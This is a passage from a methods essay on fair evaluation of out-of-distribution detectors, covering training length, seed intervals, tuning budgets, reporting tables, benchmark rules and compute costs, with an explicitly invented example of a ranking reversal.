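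The amount of training data can likewise affect how far a new score beats the likelihood. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* varied the size of the training set, starting from 125 segments from 25 people, and tested detectors on recordings with the wrong sampling rate. More data generally improved detection but made the plain likelihood worse. With the full training set, SITN scored 0.989 and the likelihood 0.143.

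### When the order depends on training length

This invented example compares two scores, A and B, on the same five models after 10 and 200 epochs of training. All AUROCs use held-out ID images.

| Seed | A, 10 epochs | B, 10 epochs | A, 200 epochs | B, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
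| 5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A beats B by 0.03 when A is trained for 10 epochs and B for 200, but B beats A by 0.05 when both are trained for 200. The next table gives each comparison with a 95% interval over seeds, calculated as the mean difference plus or minus 2.776 × SD/√5, where SD is the standard deviation of the five paired differences and 2.776 is the critical value of Student's t for five seeds.

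| Comparison | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A at 10 epochs minus B at 200 | +0.030 | +0.021 to +0.039 |
| A minus B, both at 10 | +0.040 | +0.031 to +0.049 |
| A minus B, both at 200 | −0.050 | −0.070 to −0.030 |
| A minus B, averaged over both lengths | −0.005 | −0.019 to +0.009 |
| Change in A minus B from 10 to 200 epochs | −0.090 | −0.102 to −0.078 |

The mismatched comparison in the first row has a narrow interval that excludes zero. More seeds would narrow it further but would not correct for the difference in training length. Averaging over both lengths is also misleading, because it makes the two scores look about equal when each is clearly ahead at one of the lengths.

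The last row measures the interaction between method and training length. The effect of choosing A over B depends on how long the model trained, so there is no single way to split the 0.03 into a part due to the method and a part due to training. If the method's effect is measured at 10 epochs, the method contributes +0.04 and the change in training length contributes −0.01. If it is measured at 200 epochs, the contributions are −0.05 and +0.08.

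A suitable report would read: "A leads B by 0.040 (95% interval 0.031 to 0.049) after 10 epochs and trails by 0.050 (0.030 to 0.070) after 200." If the researchers had fixed 200 epochs in advance, they would report B's lead as the main result and show A's lead at 10 epochs beside it.

Comparing A after 10 epochs of training with B after 200 can still be fair if the claim is about complete detectors, each with its own stopping rule. The rules would have to select those epochs without using OOD scores. The result would then show that one complete detector beats the other, but not that A is the better score.

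Pairing also makes the intervals narrower. At 200 epochs, the standard error of the difference is 0.007 with pairing and 0.012 if the analysis treats the two columns as independent. Papers should publish the AUROC for every seed, because readers cannot calculate a paired interval from separate means and standard deviations.

The number of seeds needed depends on the spread of the differences and the size of the lead. A 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The spread varies greatly between scores. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detectors built on image classifiers, tested many methods on the same three CIFAR-10 classifiers. On OOD images similar to CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.002 for a nearest-neighbour detector and 0.024 for one based on Mahalanobis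 distance, which gives intervals of about ±0.005 and ±0.06.

Bomatter and colleagues resampled the test images 10,000 times and obtained AUROC intervals of 0.796 to 0.808 for DoSE and 0.785 to 0.796 for typicality on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These intervals show how much the AUROCs would vary with new images and the same trained model, but not whether DoSE's lead of 0.012 would remain after retraining. The team had also trained five models with different starting parameters to test WAIC. Computing DoSE and typicality on all five could test whether the lead remains, without any further training.

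### Methods that need their own model

Likelihood ratios, WAIC and some diffusion detectors need more than the shared checkpoints. For a fair comparison, researchers should then try the same number of tuning settings for each method, choose among them using the same data, and report how many they tried.

The budget can be zero, as in the EEG benchmark. It assumed no access to OOD data, so it ran two classifier-based detectors, ODIN and ASH, with settings from their original papers. This gives all methods the same access to data, but settings developed for images may not suit EEG.

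Tuning can also use altered ID data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses a diffusion model to combine reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. To choose which layer to measure, it rotates and flips ID calibration images and selects the layer that best separates the altered images from the originals. Rival methods could use the same altered images to tune their own settings. This tuning uses no test outliers, although good performance on the altered images may not carry over to other OOD data.

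Detectors that are tuned equally can still need different amounts of compute. WAIC with five models takes about five times as much compute to train as a single-model score, so a fair set of baselines includes the mean log-likelihood of the same five models. Any difference between that mean and WAIC comes from the variance term. Bomatter and colleagues found that, compared with a single model's likelihood, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.332 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but lowered it from 0.980 to 0.745 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

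Each method's model also needs its own fit measurements. Cook and colleagues tested three flow architectures on the same classifier features. These were the AUROCs:

| Flow on CIFAR-10 features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 0.921 | 0.863 |
| Glow | 0.970 | 0.859 |
| Residual Flow | 0.969 | 0.803 |

The paper concludes that better density estimators are not necessarily better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But every flow was trained for one epoch, and the paper describes Residual Flow as slower to train than the alternatives. Residual Flow may therefore have fitted the features worse than the other flows after one epoch, regardless of how well it could fit them with more training. To support the conclusion, the table would need to include each flow's held-out NLL and results at a second training length.

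A comparison needs at least two training lengths per method to show whether the results depend on training. A likelihood ratio uses two models, so early and late checkpoints of each give four combinations. If one method's lowest AUROC across the tested lengths is clearly above the other's highest, no choice among those lengths would reverse the ranking. In the invented example, A's AUROC ranges from 0.82 to 0.90 and B's from 0.86 to 0.87, so the ranking depends on which training lengths are compared.

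### A reporting table

The table below shows a compact report for the invented example. The values for the fit measurements are also invented. In cells with two values, the first is for 10 epochs and the second for 200. NLLs are in bits per dimension.

| Entry | Example | Warning sign | Conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training NLL | 3.70, 3.30 | Still falling quickly at the last checkpoint | The ranking holds for fully trained models |
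| Held-out NLL | 3.71, 3.50 | Well above the best comparable published value | Poor detection is the fault of the score and not the model |
| Generalization gap | 0.01, 0.20 | Large compared with the spread of the NLLs | A threshold set on training images gives the intended false-alarm rate |
| Training-versus-test AUROC | A: 0.51, 0.61; B: 0.50, 0.54 | Far enough from 0.5 to affect the claimed lead | A lead measured on training images reflects OOD detection |
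| Stopping rule | 200 epochs, fixed in advance | Chosen after seeing the test OOD scores | The AUROC estimates performance on unseen OOD data |
| Calibration split | 5,000 validation images for both scores | Different splits for the two scores | A small lead comes from the score |
| AUROC by checkpoint | A: 0.90, 0.82; B: 0.86, 0.87 | The order changes | One score is better regardless of training length |

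Each warning sign rules out only the conclusion in its row. Results from a model with a poor held-out NLL can still be evidence that A beats B on that model, but not that A would also beat B on a model with a better NLL. Likewise, a large generalization gap does not invalidate an AUROC computed on held-out images.

In the example, the training-versus-test AUROC for A is 0.61 after 200 epochs. A researcher who used training images as the ID data would measure an OOD-detection AUROC of about 0.88 for A and 0.89 for B, estimated with the same rough normal correction as before. B's lead would shrink from 0.05 to less than 0.01 because A benefits more from having been trained on those images. Reporting the control lets readers see how much the choice of ID images would have mattered.

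The table gives no numerical limits because the evidence doesn't support any that would hold across datasets and scores. A control value of 0.51 could account for much of a lead of 0.01 but hardly any of a lead of 0.15. Limits on NLL would be even harder to justify because a model with worse held-out NLL can be the better detector.

The report should give AUROCs separately for each OOD set, because an average over sets can hide a reversal just as an average over checkpoints can. It should also include the standard deviation of each score on held-out ID data.

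### What current benchmarks require

*OpenOOD v1.5* has the most detailed rules of the benchmarks considered here, but it excludes generative detectors on the grounds that they had not yet been shown to work at ImageNet scale, were generally less competitive, and often need specialised models and training. Its rules therefore don't apply to papers on likelihood-based detection, though many of the rules would transfer.

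The benchmark provides ID and OOD validation images. For CIFAR-10, it takes 1,000 images from the official test split for validation and leaves 9,000 for testing. The OOD validation set contains 1,000 images in 20 categories from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Researchers use the validation data to tune each method and select the "best" checkpoint.

Tuning on a separate OOD validation set is better than tuning on the test images, which the OpenOOD team criticises in earlier work. But the test OOD data includes other Tiny ImageNet categories, whose images come from the same source as the validation images and may share low-level features with them. The chosen settings could therefore suit Tiny ImageNet better than SVHN or an unfamiliar kind of input. A likelihood benchmark that aims to measure detection without known outliers would have to drop the OOD validation set.

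The next table compares the rules in OpenOOD with the practice in two recent works on generative detectors.

| Work | Validation data | Training runs | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | ID and OOD | Three, except on ImageNet-1k | Selected with the validation data |
| Bomatter and colleagues | ID only | One model per dataset, five for WAIC | Lowest validation loss |
| EEG benchmark | ID only | One generative model per dataset | Lowest validation loss |

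All three approaches use held-out ID data and select one checkpoint per run. In the invented example, a comparison using any of these rules would show only one side of the reversal. OpenOOD increased the number of runs from one in its first version to three, but these runs measure only the variation between seeds at the chosen checkpoint.

OpenOOD's results show that rankings can depend on the model and data. On the harder OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.906 and ASH scored 0.753. On the harder sets for ImageNet-1k, ASH scored higher, with 0.782 against 0.711 for the nearest-neighbour detector. ASH and ReAct were the best two methods on a ResNet-50 classifier, but both did much worse on transformers. These experiments varied more than model fit, so they are only indirect evidence about training length. They are still a reason not to rank methods using only one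 model.

The EEG benchmark paper criticises established leaderboards because they often allow methods to train on auxiliary OOD data. OpenOOD allows this, but it lists those methods separately and, unlike its first version, keeps their OOD training categories apart from the test categories.

A more recent benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), uses ImageNet's validation images. It applies the same ID set, OOD set and ID-based threshold in all its analyses, and documents the model checkpoints it uses. This makes the results easier to reproduce, although naming a checkpoint does not show how the results would change with another one.

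Javid and colleagues tune only on ID data and say they ran multiple seeds, but their main table gives AUROCs without intervals. DUO averages 0.897 over 12 dataset pairs, and EigenScore, the strongest competing method, averages 0.838. The two methods differ by 0.015 or less on six of the pairs, and intervals over seeds could change how readers interpret those results. The lead of 0.176 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is much less likely to depend on the seed.

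The same table lists an AUROC of 0.545 for the NLL of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Heng and colleagues reported 0.091 for the same kind of score on the same pair of datasets. The difference could come from the model, its training or the way each team computed the NLL. A column of held-out NLLs would help readers narrow down the cause.

### Cost and released checkpoints

The crossed design takes a manageable amount of compute for small images. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one L40S GPU to train a model, and about 6 minutes to compute 1,000 likelihoods. At those rates, training five seeds on one dataset takes 100 hours, and saving six checkpoints from each run adds almost no time. Scoring 2,000 images from each of the training, validation, test and OOD sets takes 48 minutes per checkpoint, or 24 hours for all 30 checkpoints. The total is 124 hours, about a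 quarter of the 500 hours the team spent on its comparisons, which covered three datasets and included WAIC.

With 2,000 in-distribution and 2,000 out-of-distribution images, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.009, which is small enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the example. For smaller differences, the researcher can score the full test sets at the few checkpoints where the methods are close.

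For some detectors, scoring takes more compute than training. Javid and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds per image for DUO, 9.5 for EigenScore and 191 for LMD, processing one image at a time. At that speed, LMD would need about 530 hours to score 10,000 images at a single checkpoint. Testing such a method at two checkpoints on a small random subset of images is more realistic than a full crossed design.

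A group that cannot train image models can compute all the scores with one released checkpoint on the same held-out images, and resample those images for paired intervals. It can also run the training-versus-test control if the release identifies the training split. With only one checkpoint, it cannot measure variation between seeds or the effect of training length, and its conclusion has to name the model. To measure the effect of training length for one seed, it would need several checkpoints from the same training run. Final models from several seeds would let it measure variation between seeds, but not the effect of training length.

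Running the whole design takes less compute with detectors that work on classifier features. Cook and colleagues trained a flow for one epoch on the features of each of 80 released ImageNet classifiers. A small group could instead take a few of those classifiers and train several flows on each, with different seeds and checkpoints from the first epoch to well past the lowest validation loss. Because the classifiers would stay the same, the results would show how the flow's training affects detection on those features, though not how the same scores behave on pixels.
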